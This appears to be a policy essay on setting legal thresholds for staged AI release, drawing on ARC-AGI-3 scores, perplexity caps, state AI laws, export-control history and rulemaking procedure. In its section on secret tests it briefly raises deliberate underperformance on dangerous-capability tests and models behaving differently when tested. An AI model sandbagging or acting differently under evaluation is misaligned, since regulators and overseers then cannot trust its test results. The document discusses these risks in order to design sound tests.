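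GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on an adapted setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. If a law had held back every model that scored above 80 per cent, the choice of setup would have determined whether it held back this one.

ARC Prize's two test setups came out of a dispute with OpenAI. In July OpenAI reported that two settings it uses in its own products had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. One keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, compaction, summarises old material when the conversation grows long. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it left out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September it was reporting results from both setups. ARC Prize's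 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter for OpenAI's own features.

The standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies. But a stage boundary depends on what users will be able to do, and OpenAI's customers get the retained reasoning, so a release law should use the higher figure. It should also require testers to name the harness with every score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the prominence of the 99.9 per cent score. Comparing that score with GPT-5.6's 7.8 per cent, for example, attributes the whole gain to the new model, when part of it came from the adapter.

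OpenAI was arguing for conditions that raised its score, because a high score helps to sell a model. Under a law that restricted high scorers, OpenAI would gain from the standard harness and could reasonably defend it as the neutral choice. If a legislature copied an existing test into such a law, the people who run the test would face pressure to lower scores instead of raising them.

A model's score also depends on its reasoning setting. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent at its highest setting and 17.5 at the low one. With reasoning switched off it scored 35.2, twice its score at the low setting, so a tester can't assume that any single setting will show the most a model can do. One run at each of the six settings cost about $240,000 in total at retail prices. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so nobody can tell how much of the odd result at the low setting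 was chance. Its testing policy caps a run at $10,000, which every one of these runs exceeded. Five runs at each setting would cost a regulator about $1.2 million for one test of one model, and the law would have to specify who pays.

Even the meaning of "human level" depended on the scoring. People can complete all the games, but the score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get 48 per cent. A statute that set its cutoff at human performance could mean either completing every game or scoring 48 per cent.

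Outsiders can also change the result after a release. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the company's own harness, against an official score of 30.16. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because ARC Prize withholds the tasks behind its official scores and Strands presumably used the public ones. The gap is still large enough to matter for a stage boundary, since a customer with API access could have built the same harness. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them fail. A legal test result would need to expire in the same way, including when someone builds a better harness.

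### Published tests and secret ones

OpenAI and Strands could run these experiments because ARC Prize publishes some of its tasks. Anyone can repeat a published test, find faults in it and dispute the conditions. Developers can also train on it, and ARC Prize bases its official scores on a second, unpublished set of tasks.

A developer facing a release restriction would want its model to score low. If the developer knew the 50 simulated networks, it could train the model to do badly on them without reducing its wider hacking ability. Keeping the networks secret matters more here than for preventing inflated scores, because a suspiciously high score invites questions while a low one looks like good news. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, which makes a low score weaker evidence than a high one.

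Test questions are hard to keep secret when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send the questions there. ARC Prize calls the tasks it uses for such models "semi-private". It makes companies agree not to keep the data, admits that some tasks may leak over time, and releases a new version of the test about once a year. It also switches off web search during tests, since a search could carry the tasks onto the internet. For its public competition, it uses a third set of tasks that it shares with only a few trusted parties. A regulator could go further by requiring developers to deliver a copy of the model to a secure facility. The US National Security Agency classifies its own AI benchmarks.

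Comparing scores on published and secret tasks is one way to detect training on the published ones. ARC Prize does this, but for ARC-AGI-3 submissions it accepts a difference of up to 15 percentage points as normal. That margin is reasonable for a ranking but too loose for a law, because scores of 50 and 65 would count as consistent even if they fell on opposite sides of a legal cutoff of 60.

Keeping test tasks secret makes the process less fair to companies. A company that loses months of sales because of a test will want to see the questions its model answered well enough to trigger the delay, and a court may take its side. One compromise is to publish the method, the scoring rules and some sample tasks, keep the live tasks secret, and release each set once it is no longer in use. An independent panel could hear challenges to individual tasks in private. Brundage and colleagues propose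 a similar process for audits, in which companies have a formal chance to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its policy but not each result.

A legal test also needs to produce results sooner than a ranking does. ARC Prize promises to publish its results on an unreleased model within 30 days of the public release, by which time the decision to release it would already have been made. Developers cooperate with ARC Prize voluntarily, and it accepts donations from AI companies, which it discloses and says buy no influence. A tester with the power to delay a release would need a right of access to the model before each stage and, preferably, funding from outside the AI companies.

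### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Separate tests for each harm are expensive and go out of date, which makes a single general measure attractive. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by how well they predict text and build shared safety standards on the comparison. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far capabilities may grow. The limits would apply to training and not to release, so their bearing on stages is again indirect. But like a staging law, they would require a number that means the same at every company.

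A language model predicts text one fragment at a time, giving a probability to each possible next fragment. Write p for the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. Then:

loss = average of −ln p over the whole text

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options, and lower values are better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and reports that the company's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Those losses correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.1. Under the proposal, developers would stop at an agreed level until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone.

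Unlike training compute, loss falls when a developer finds better methods or data, so a limit on loss would catch an efficient small model. But developers measure loss straight after pre-training, so it leaves out whatever later training adds. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The main one is that models with similar loss can differ in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its successor o1 had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. The later o3 reached 149 with roughly the same loss, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of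 the gain came from reinforcement learning. A cap on loss would encourage laboratories to do more of it, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

There is some evidence on how much a cap would miss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose raw versions predicted text equally well. Their capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as that of the best open-weight models overall (95 per cent interval, 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading closed models, a cap could at best halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over neatly, because companies under a cap would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

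Comparing companies is the harder problem for a law. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, which OpenAI keeps private and out of training, so a loss of 0.8 at one can't be compared with 0.8 at the other. Companies also divide text into fragments differently, so a score per fragment would differ even on identical text. A shared test would need one secret body of text, a loss measured per character, and someone other than a developer to hold the text and run the test. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in either of OpenAI's essays, while Kaplan raises the idea of evaluators who work inside the laboratories.

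A neutral tester would still have to deal with gaming. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would look weaker than it was because it would predict ordinary text poorly for its abilities. They support a perplexity limit as one part of a larger scheme, but prefer other ways to slow development. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity is detached from evaluations that anyone can act on. A regulator can't tell from a loss of 0.76 whether a model can help an unskilled attacker. Regulators could therefore use perplexity as a starting filter, like compute, but not to establish that a model is ready for the next stage.

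Even as a filter, a loss threshold would need frequent updating. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, a model would reach a threshold set 0.05 below the best existing model's loss in about four months, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

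## Legislatures writing thresholds into statute

Models can now exceed a threshold within months. If a legislature has written the figure into an act, it must then pass another act or leave an outdated number in force. California, New York and Illinois have still written numbers for frontier AI into statute. These coverage thresholds determine which companies must publish safety documents and report serious incidents, so they are only indirect evidence about release stages. But they show how legislators choose a figure and plan to keep it current. A US law from the late 1990s on computer exports, also indirect evidence, shows what happened when Congress set a performance figure for machines that were improving quickly.

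### Reasons to fix the number in an act

Some numbers in a release law would express how much harm the public should tolerate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. In July 2025 the bill's casualty threshold was still 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). No expert could have shown which number was correct. Voters can remove the legislators who made the choice, but they cannot remove an agency's staff or a standards committee.

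A statutory figure is also predictable. Developers plan large training runs long in advance, and the figure can change only through a bill that they can read and oppose. SB 53 ties its heavier duties to revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company knows in January whether its revenue exceeds the threshold. Predictability would matter more under a release law, because a company that learned late of a compulsory 90-day stage might already have promised the model to customers.

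Writing a threshold into statute limits how officials can change it later. An agency with power to redefine a threshold might extend the law to companies that the legislature meant to spare, or raise the figure until the law covers hardly anyone. A president can also remove a threshold set by executive order without a vote in Congress, as President Trump did in January 2025 when he rescinded President Biden's 2023 order and its 10^26 threshold. The same figure in California's act will stay until the state legislature amends it, unless a court or a federal law overrides it.

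Precise statutory text is a weaker defence against officials who don't enforce it. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so if the attorney general never sued, the duties would have no effect even though the thresholds were still law.

### How legislators bargain over numbers

SB 53's history is part of the case against writing thresholds into statute. In September 2025 the same Assembly committee listed the changes that had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. The revenue threshold for large developers had risen from $100 million to $500 million, the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and a requirement for independent audits from 2030 had been removed. The committee presented the higher revenue threshold as a concession, not as a response to evidence about which companies are dangerous. A legislature can make such a change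 by vote alone, whereas a US agency would normally have to publish reasons that a court could review.

Legislators also have little time for any one subject. An amendment has to pass both chambers and get the governor's signature, and many state legislatures sit for only part of the year. If a state had written a 60 per cent cutoff on ARC-AGI-3 into law in March 2026, its legislators might not have met again before a model passed it in September.

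The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and co-authors, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the same difficulty as a dilemma in which acting early may entrench policies that do not work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Both arguments apply to some parts of a stage boundary more than others. A test score becomes outdated quickly, but the harm the test is meant to detect, the minimum length of a stage and the burden of proof do not, so a legislature could fix those without revisiting them each year.

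### Three states and nearly one definition

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois law follow California's. Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). All three laws use a training compute threshold to determine which models are covered and a revenue threshold to determine which companies owe the heavier duties. The compute threshold applies to foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

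| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Company with the heavier duties | Developer of such a model with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Same | Same |
| Who can change the figures | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology, due from January 2027 | Legislature; a new state office can make rules under the act | Legislature, with yearly advice from the state emergency management agency, due from January 2029 |
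| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amended in 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. Both count the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. This goes against Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training, and it will capture some of the later training that the older method misses.

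New York started from a different definition. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version the governor first signed covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of those at a computing cost above $5 million. It defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing in total. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that Governor Hochul and the legislature's leaders had already agreed to replace these figures when she signed the act. The amendment was law by April 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes its new revenue test as identical to California's.

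Matching California spared companies a second set of definitions, but New York lost two useful features of its first text. One was a clause for distilled models, which California's definition lacks. Without it, a developer can train a large model, distil a small one from it and have no duties for the small one. The other was a threshold based on spending, which measures how much AI a company is building, rather than revenue, which measures its sales. A laboratory that spent $400 million on training and earned $50 million would have been a large developer under the first text. Under the amended one it has only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer, however capable its model is.

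The new office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the office has rulemaking authority. A general rulemaking power ordinarily lets an agency specify how to count operations, but not change a figure written into the act.

The statutes still differ slightly in wording. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. Illinois has no clause about the person's own use and refers to anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". A company that downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^24 of its own would fall well short of California's threshold, because only its own operations count. A lawyer in Illinois could argue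 that the law covers the company because the modified model's total includes the original run. The question would matter most after a release of open weights, when many companies modify the same model.

The California and Illinois laws also contain one rudimentary stage boundary. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation or, in Illinois, research. This definition separates testers from customers, but it treats a release to the first ten paying customers the same as a release of open weights to everyone. In both cases, these laws require the developer to publish information but not to wait for anyone's approval. A staging law would have to divide deployment into several steps.

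### California's annual review

SB 53's drafters expected its definitions to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and advise the legislature on any changes that three of the act's definitions need: the one for a frontier model, the one for a company that develops such models, and the one for the large developers that owe the heavier duties. The department can't change the thresholds itself, so 10^26 and $500 million remain in force until legislators pass an amendment.

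The act tells the department what each definition is for. The first should cover models at the frontier, the second developers who are themselves at the frontier, and the third the well-resourced ones among them. The department must also consider:

- thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and it must align with a federal definition where that fits the purposes of the act;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
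- whether a company can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it;
- how simple the definition is to apply;
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the result.

The July 2025 bill had the same criteria but used them to guide a binding decision. The attorney general would have adopted regulations defining a large developer, with 10^26 operations as the default threshold until the first regulation appeared. Extending the law to poorer developers, or to developers well behind the frontier, would have required new legislation. If the attorney general concluded that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill called for a report to the legislature with a proposal. Opponents still objected, and under the September amendments the Department of Technology would use the criteria only to give advice.

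The two versions differ most when the legislature does nothing. Under the July text, the attorney general's latest definition would have stayed in force. Under the final text, the 2025 figures stay in force even if the department recommends new ones every year. The change also moved the work to a less obvious expert. The department's established job is to approve and oversee the state's own information technology projects, which has little to do with judging how laboratories train models.

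Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains the review as a response to "scope creep", since more developers will cross a fixed compute threshold as chips improve and investment continues. This explanation is consistent with the instruction to keep the definition at the frontier, and both point towards a higher threshold. However, the act's findings also state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that additional legislation may then be necessary. Legislators gave the department no task addressing this risk, so a case for lowering the threshold would have to come from elsewhere.

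In the first review, the department asked for comments on each of the three definitions. The California Department of Technology's consultation page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, announced information sessions, set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for comments and said the department might publish them under the senders' names. The department must submit its report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. Reviewers have a real decision to make about the compute threshold, because Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about 24 models will have passed 10^26 by then, up from only a handful when the figure was chosen.

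On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced separate recommendations that the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards. Companies would undergo independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor without human input. If these duties use the existing definitions, a company just above a threshold will have much more reason to dispute it than under a law that mainly requires publication.

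Illinois gave its reviewers more time and less direction. From January 2029, its emergency management agency must send the legislature an annual report that includes "recommended updates to this Act, if any", but the act lists no criteria for those recommendations. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training run by then will be about 56 times the size of the largest when the governor signed the act (5^2.5 ≈ 56). If California changes its threshold, New York and Illinois will still keep 10^26 until their own legislators vote to change it.

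### Thresholds for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the choice of compute figure matters less than the decision to measure models at all. They would regulate a company once, for example, its yearly spending on AI research and development or on computing passes a set amount, and its duties would cover how it conducts its whole business. US law already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their products change too fast for lawmakers to regulate one by one. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office and has since moved to OpenAI.

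Critics of compute thresholds accept that laws need proxies but object to legislators' choice of training compute. California's SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set a threshold of 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which performed better because OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train, so the bill's compute threshold would have missed it.

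Counting training compute has become harder too. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or the work repeated when a failed run restarts from a saved point. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all that use might count as training. They also raise a stranger case, in which a covered model discovers a better design and the developer uses it to train a successor below the threshold. A legislature could answer each question, but another state's legislature might answer differently, and one law would then cover a model that the other did not. Developers would gain from counting in whatever way kept them just below the threshold, and regulators would have to audit training records to check the count, which would not make anyone safer.

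They think having an agency update the number regularly would not solve this, because the measure itself tracks capability less and less well. They also point to dangers that are not tied to any particular model, such as an employee sabotaging an internal safety system or a laboratory mishandling its secret methods. In mid-2025 they counted five to ten US companies at the frontier, few enough for a regulator to know individually.

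A threshold based on company spending misses small companies with dangerous models. Such cases become more likely over time because better algorithms and distillation keep lowering the cost of a given ability, and open weights let a firm with a modest budget start from someone else's expensive model. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose reducing the role of model-based rules, not abolishing them. The gap could justify keeping a narrow model-based rule, triggered by evidence of a dangerous ability, for companies below the spending threshold.

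A spending threshold also needs a definition of spending, because a company could move its research into a joint venture or book it as ordinary product development. The state laws address part of this problem by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. Training compute is growing so much faster than chips are getting cheaper that the cost of the largest run still rises more than threefold a year. A fixed dollar threshold would therefore become outdated, though somewhat more slowly than a compute threshold.

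A company's spending does not show which of its models need a slow release. Under a company threshold alone, a large developer's translation tool would have to pass through the same stages as its most capable agent, so a staging law would need a second test for individual models. The proposal still improves on the state laws in one respect. The safety frameworks in those laws apply to a large developer's frontier models, so they do not cover a model that the same company distils to below 10^26. If the law applied to the company first, a regulator could ask about everything the company planned to release and look closely at a small model that performed surprisingly well.

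### Congress and the computer export limits

The closest historical test of a technical threshold in statute is the limits on exporting powerful computers. These limits resemble staged release more than the state AI laws do, because they determined which customers could get a machine and on what conditions. When the government raised a limit, more buyers could get machines that had previously needed official clearance.

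Officials rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, calculated from the hardware's specifications. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers rated above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in that tier, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian ones. US machines then turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for 1998, which President Clinton signed in November 1997.

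The act set its own figure of 2,000 MTOPS for all buyers in the third tier. Under the 1996 policy, a company could simply ship a machine rated at 3,000 MTOPS to a Chinese bank. The act required the company to notify the Commerce Department and gave the government ten days to respond. If one of the reviewing departments objected, the company had to apply for a licence. The act also required officials to check on such machines after delivery.

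The president could raise the threshold by sending Congress a report justifying the change, and the new level took effect 180 days later unless Congress passed a law to stop it. In October 2000 Congress shortened the wait to 60 days.

| Notice required above (MTOPS) | Announced | In force |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Act of November 1997 | February 1998 |
| 6,500 | July 1999 | January 2000 |
| 12,500 | February 2000 | August 2000 |
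| 28,000 | August 2000 | February 2001 |
| 85,000 | January 2001 | March 2001 |
| 190,000 | January 2002 | March 2002 |

The limit rose 95-fold in about four years, or roughly threefold a year, which is slower than the current growth in training compute for frontier models. Even so, the 180-day wait meant that the limit lagged behind the computers on sale. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that went on sale in 1999, exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, and Apple used the export restriction in its advertising. Two weeks after the 12,500 limit took effect, the president announced the next one. The 28,000 limit lasted less than a month before 85,000 replaced it. Every change raised the limit. Computer makers had a strong commercial interest in higher limits, and no group of comparable influence gained from lower ones. A staging law would face the same imbalance, which is a problem if one of its thresholds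 needs to fall as algorithms improve.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, now the Government Accountability Office, examined the controls repeatedly. In 1998 it criticised the evidence for relaxing them in 1996. The administration had relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which the GAO judged to lack the data to show that such computers were already too widely available to control. Officials also had not analysed what countries of concern could do with the computers.

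To improve the reasons given for each increase, the act required the president's report to cover the availability of comparable computers from other countries, the military uses of machines at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. In *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High-Performance Computer Controls* (2002), the GAO found that the justification for 190,000 MTOPS fell short of these requirements. The year before, it had reached a similar judgement on the rise to 85,000. Both increases took effect anyway, because even an inadequate report started the waiting period. A staging law that borrowed this arrangement could prevent this by pausing the waiting period until an independent body confirmed that the report addressed every required question.

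The GAO's most serious finding, in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), was that buyers could link many uncontrolled computers together to exceed the performance limit for a single machine. Changing the number could not fix this, because the limit applied to each machine separately. Training compute has a similar weakness as a measure when a developer distils a model or a user uses a lot of compute for inference. The president could raise the limit in months, but the Commerce Department did not replace the measure, MTOPS, until 2006.

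## Regulators setting stages by rule

The computer export law only let the president raise a threshold that Congress had chosen. A legislature can go much further through delegated rulemaking and let an agency choose the threshold, the test and even the stages. The agency's rules then bind companies as a statute would, but the agency has to follow a set procedure, and a court can strike the rules down.

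### From a statutory power to a binding number

Suppose a US agency wants to forbid developers from publishing a model's weights if novices using the model complete more than 20 per cent of a biology test. Congress first has to pass an act giving the agency that power, for example by telling the Commerce Secretary to set, by rule, the test results above which a developer may not publish weights. If Congress writes "biological tests" in the act, the agency can't switch to a hacking test later, even if hacking results become worrying.

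The agency then publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires the notice to cite the legal authority and describe the substance of the rule, and courts expect the agency to disclose the data behind it. Because the test's tasks have to stay secret, the agency would need to withhold them while publishing its method and its reasons for choosing 20 per cent. If the rule is significant, a White House office reviews the draft before the proposal and again before the final version, and can take 90 days each time.

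Anyone may comment on the proposal, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency must answer every significant point, so a developer with good data on how its models behave can force officials to address that data. The final rule may differ from the proposal, but only in ways the public could have anticipated. Moving the cutoff from 20 to 15 per cent would probably be allowed, but replacing the biology test with a different kind of test would require a new proposal.

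The agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, and the rule takes effect at least 30 days later. Rules with an economic effect of $100 million a year or more take effect after 60 days, during which Congress can begin to overturn them by joint resolution. If Congress succeeds, the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it. A resolution prompted by one badly judged threshold could therefore leave a staging law with no thresholds.

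Finally, a company can sue, arguing that the agency exceeded its power, skipped a step or chose the figure arbitrarily. To defeat the last claim, the agency must show a reasoned connection between its evidence and its number. The same test applies when an agency removes a rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the Reagan administration's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because officials had not adequately explained the repeal. A later administration therefore can't drop a threshold set by rule as easily as President Trump dropped the one in the 2023 executive order. Since a 2024 decision, *Corner Post*, a company can challenge a rule up to six years after the rule first harms it, so a startup founded in 2032 could challenge a threshold from 2027.

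Every later change to a rule goes through the same steps as the original. An agency may skip public comment if it has "good cause", though courts read this exception narrowly. The discovery that a popular model can design pathogens would plausibly qualify. The agency can also write a formula into the rule, such as a cutoff set at the median score of human experts on the current version of the test. Comments and lawsuits would then concern the formula, and the cutoff would change whenever officials ran a new test, without repeating those steps.

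Regulators can take longer to settle definitions than numbers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled the definition of the incidents that companies must report. A staging rule would have to define "release", "selected partner" and "open weights" before anyone could apply the 20 per cent.

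### Delegated acts and the EU's threshold

The EU's equivalent is the delegated act. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let the European Commission, the EU's executive, supplement or amend the law's "non-essential elements". The law must define the power's objectives, content, scope and duration. Article 97 of the AI Act grants this power for five years from August 2024 and renews it automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, objects.

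To change a threshold, the Commission consults experts named by the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public feedback. It then adopts the act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect. They can block the act or withdraw the Commission's power, but they can't amend the act. Blocking it requires a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. A company can challenge the act in the EU's courts, but it must show that the act affects it directly. US law gives regulated companies a more reliable way to challenge a rule in court.

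Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. The Commission must adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but the Commission itself judges when it is necessary.

The Commission can also designate individual models that fall below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and how many people use the model. It can also amend that list by delegated act. A developer above the threshold may argue that its model is an exception, and one whose model the Commission has designated may ask for a reassessment after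 six months. Designation could catch distilled models that fall below a compute threshold, if someone notices them.

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to count training compute, its best-documented step on the threshold, without using either power. The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. They don't bind the courts, but a company that ignored them would be taking a risk, and the Commission could issue them without waiting for objections. The threshold was still 10^25 operations in the autumn of 2026, although dozens of models had passed it.

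The EU AI Act requires a developer whose model has systemic risk to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights, but it does not set release stages. Once the developer has met these duties, it may release the model as widely as it likes. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had enforcement powers, including the power to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can use these powers to return a hosted model to an earlier stage of release, but they would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

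### South Korea's blank space

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold set by presidential decree. Operators of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry. The government drafts such decrees, publishes them for comment and adopts them in cabinet without a vote in the National Assembly.

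The decree took effect with the act on 22 January 2026. It set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and added conditions on how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. Officials indicated at the time that no existing model met all the conditions, and the ministry promised at least a year without fines.

If the Commission does nothing, the EU threshold stays at 10^25, which is outdated but still covers models, whereas Korea's duties would have covered nobody without a decree. But the Korean government can replace its 10^26 threshold with a different measure of compute by amending its own decree, while the Commission must first give two legislative bodies time to object. For release stages, a missing rule is more dangerous than a slow amendment, because a developer could publish weights while officials were still drafting. A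 legislature can avoid both problems by writing a provisional figure into the act and letting the regulator replace it, as California's July 2025 bill would have done.

### Three bills in Congress

US federal law had no such threshold at the end of 2026. The June executive order relied on companies' cooperation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined consumer and AI safety organisations in a letter asking senators to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory and enforceable standards. In the same week, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described Senate negotiations on a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI firms, allow the government to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

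By 4 December three bills were competing. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. But the bills divide the decisions about a release quite differently.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, comes closest to a mandatory stage boundary. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a licensing regime that would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. Independent verification organisations, outside bodies authorised to check developers, would do the testing. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress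 Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* had praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that the law should require them everywhere. A single approval would treat access for 50 hospitals the same as publication of the weights. For the licence to work as a series of stages, the regulator would need to issue approvals limited to a stated group of users or to a hosted service.

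Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave most decisions with the developer. It has changed several times. The first version, a June draft, became H.R. 9925 in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the Republican Jay Obernolte, Trahan and others as sponsors and the bill as pending in committee. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later substantial modifications. Heavier duties fall on companies that, together with their affiliates, spent more than set amounts on AI development over the previous 36 months. This is close to the spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended, and the three-year window makes it harder for a company to escape by shifting costs between years.

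Those thresholds decide who has duties, while decisions about a particular model stay in the company's safety framework. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports this design for avoiding "baking detailed technical standards into law". A licensed verifier judges whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate, and an auditor certifies that companies follow them. The Commerce Department sets the criteria for licences and intervenes only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan's revised bill, which Obernolte has not joined, still has no binding federal safety standards, but it drops a contentious provision in the July version that would have displaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace* called that provision a bold bet for a bill that might itself not survive review.

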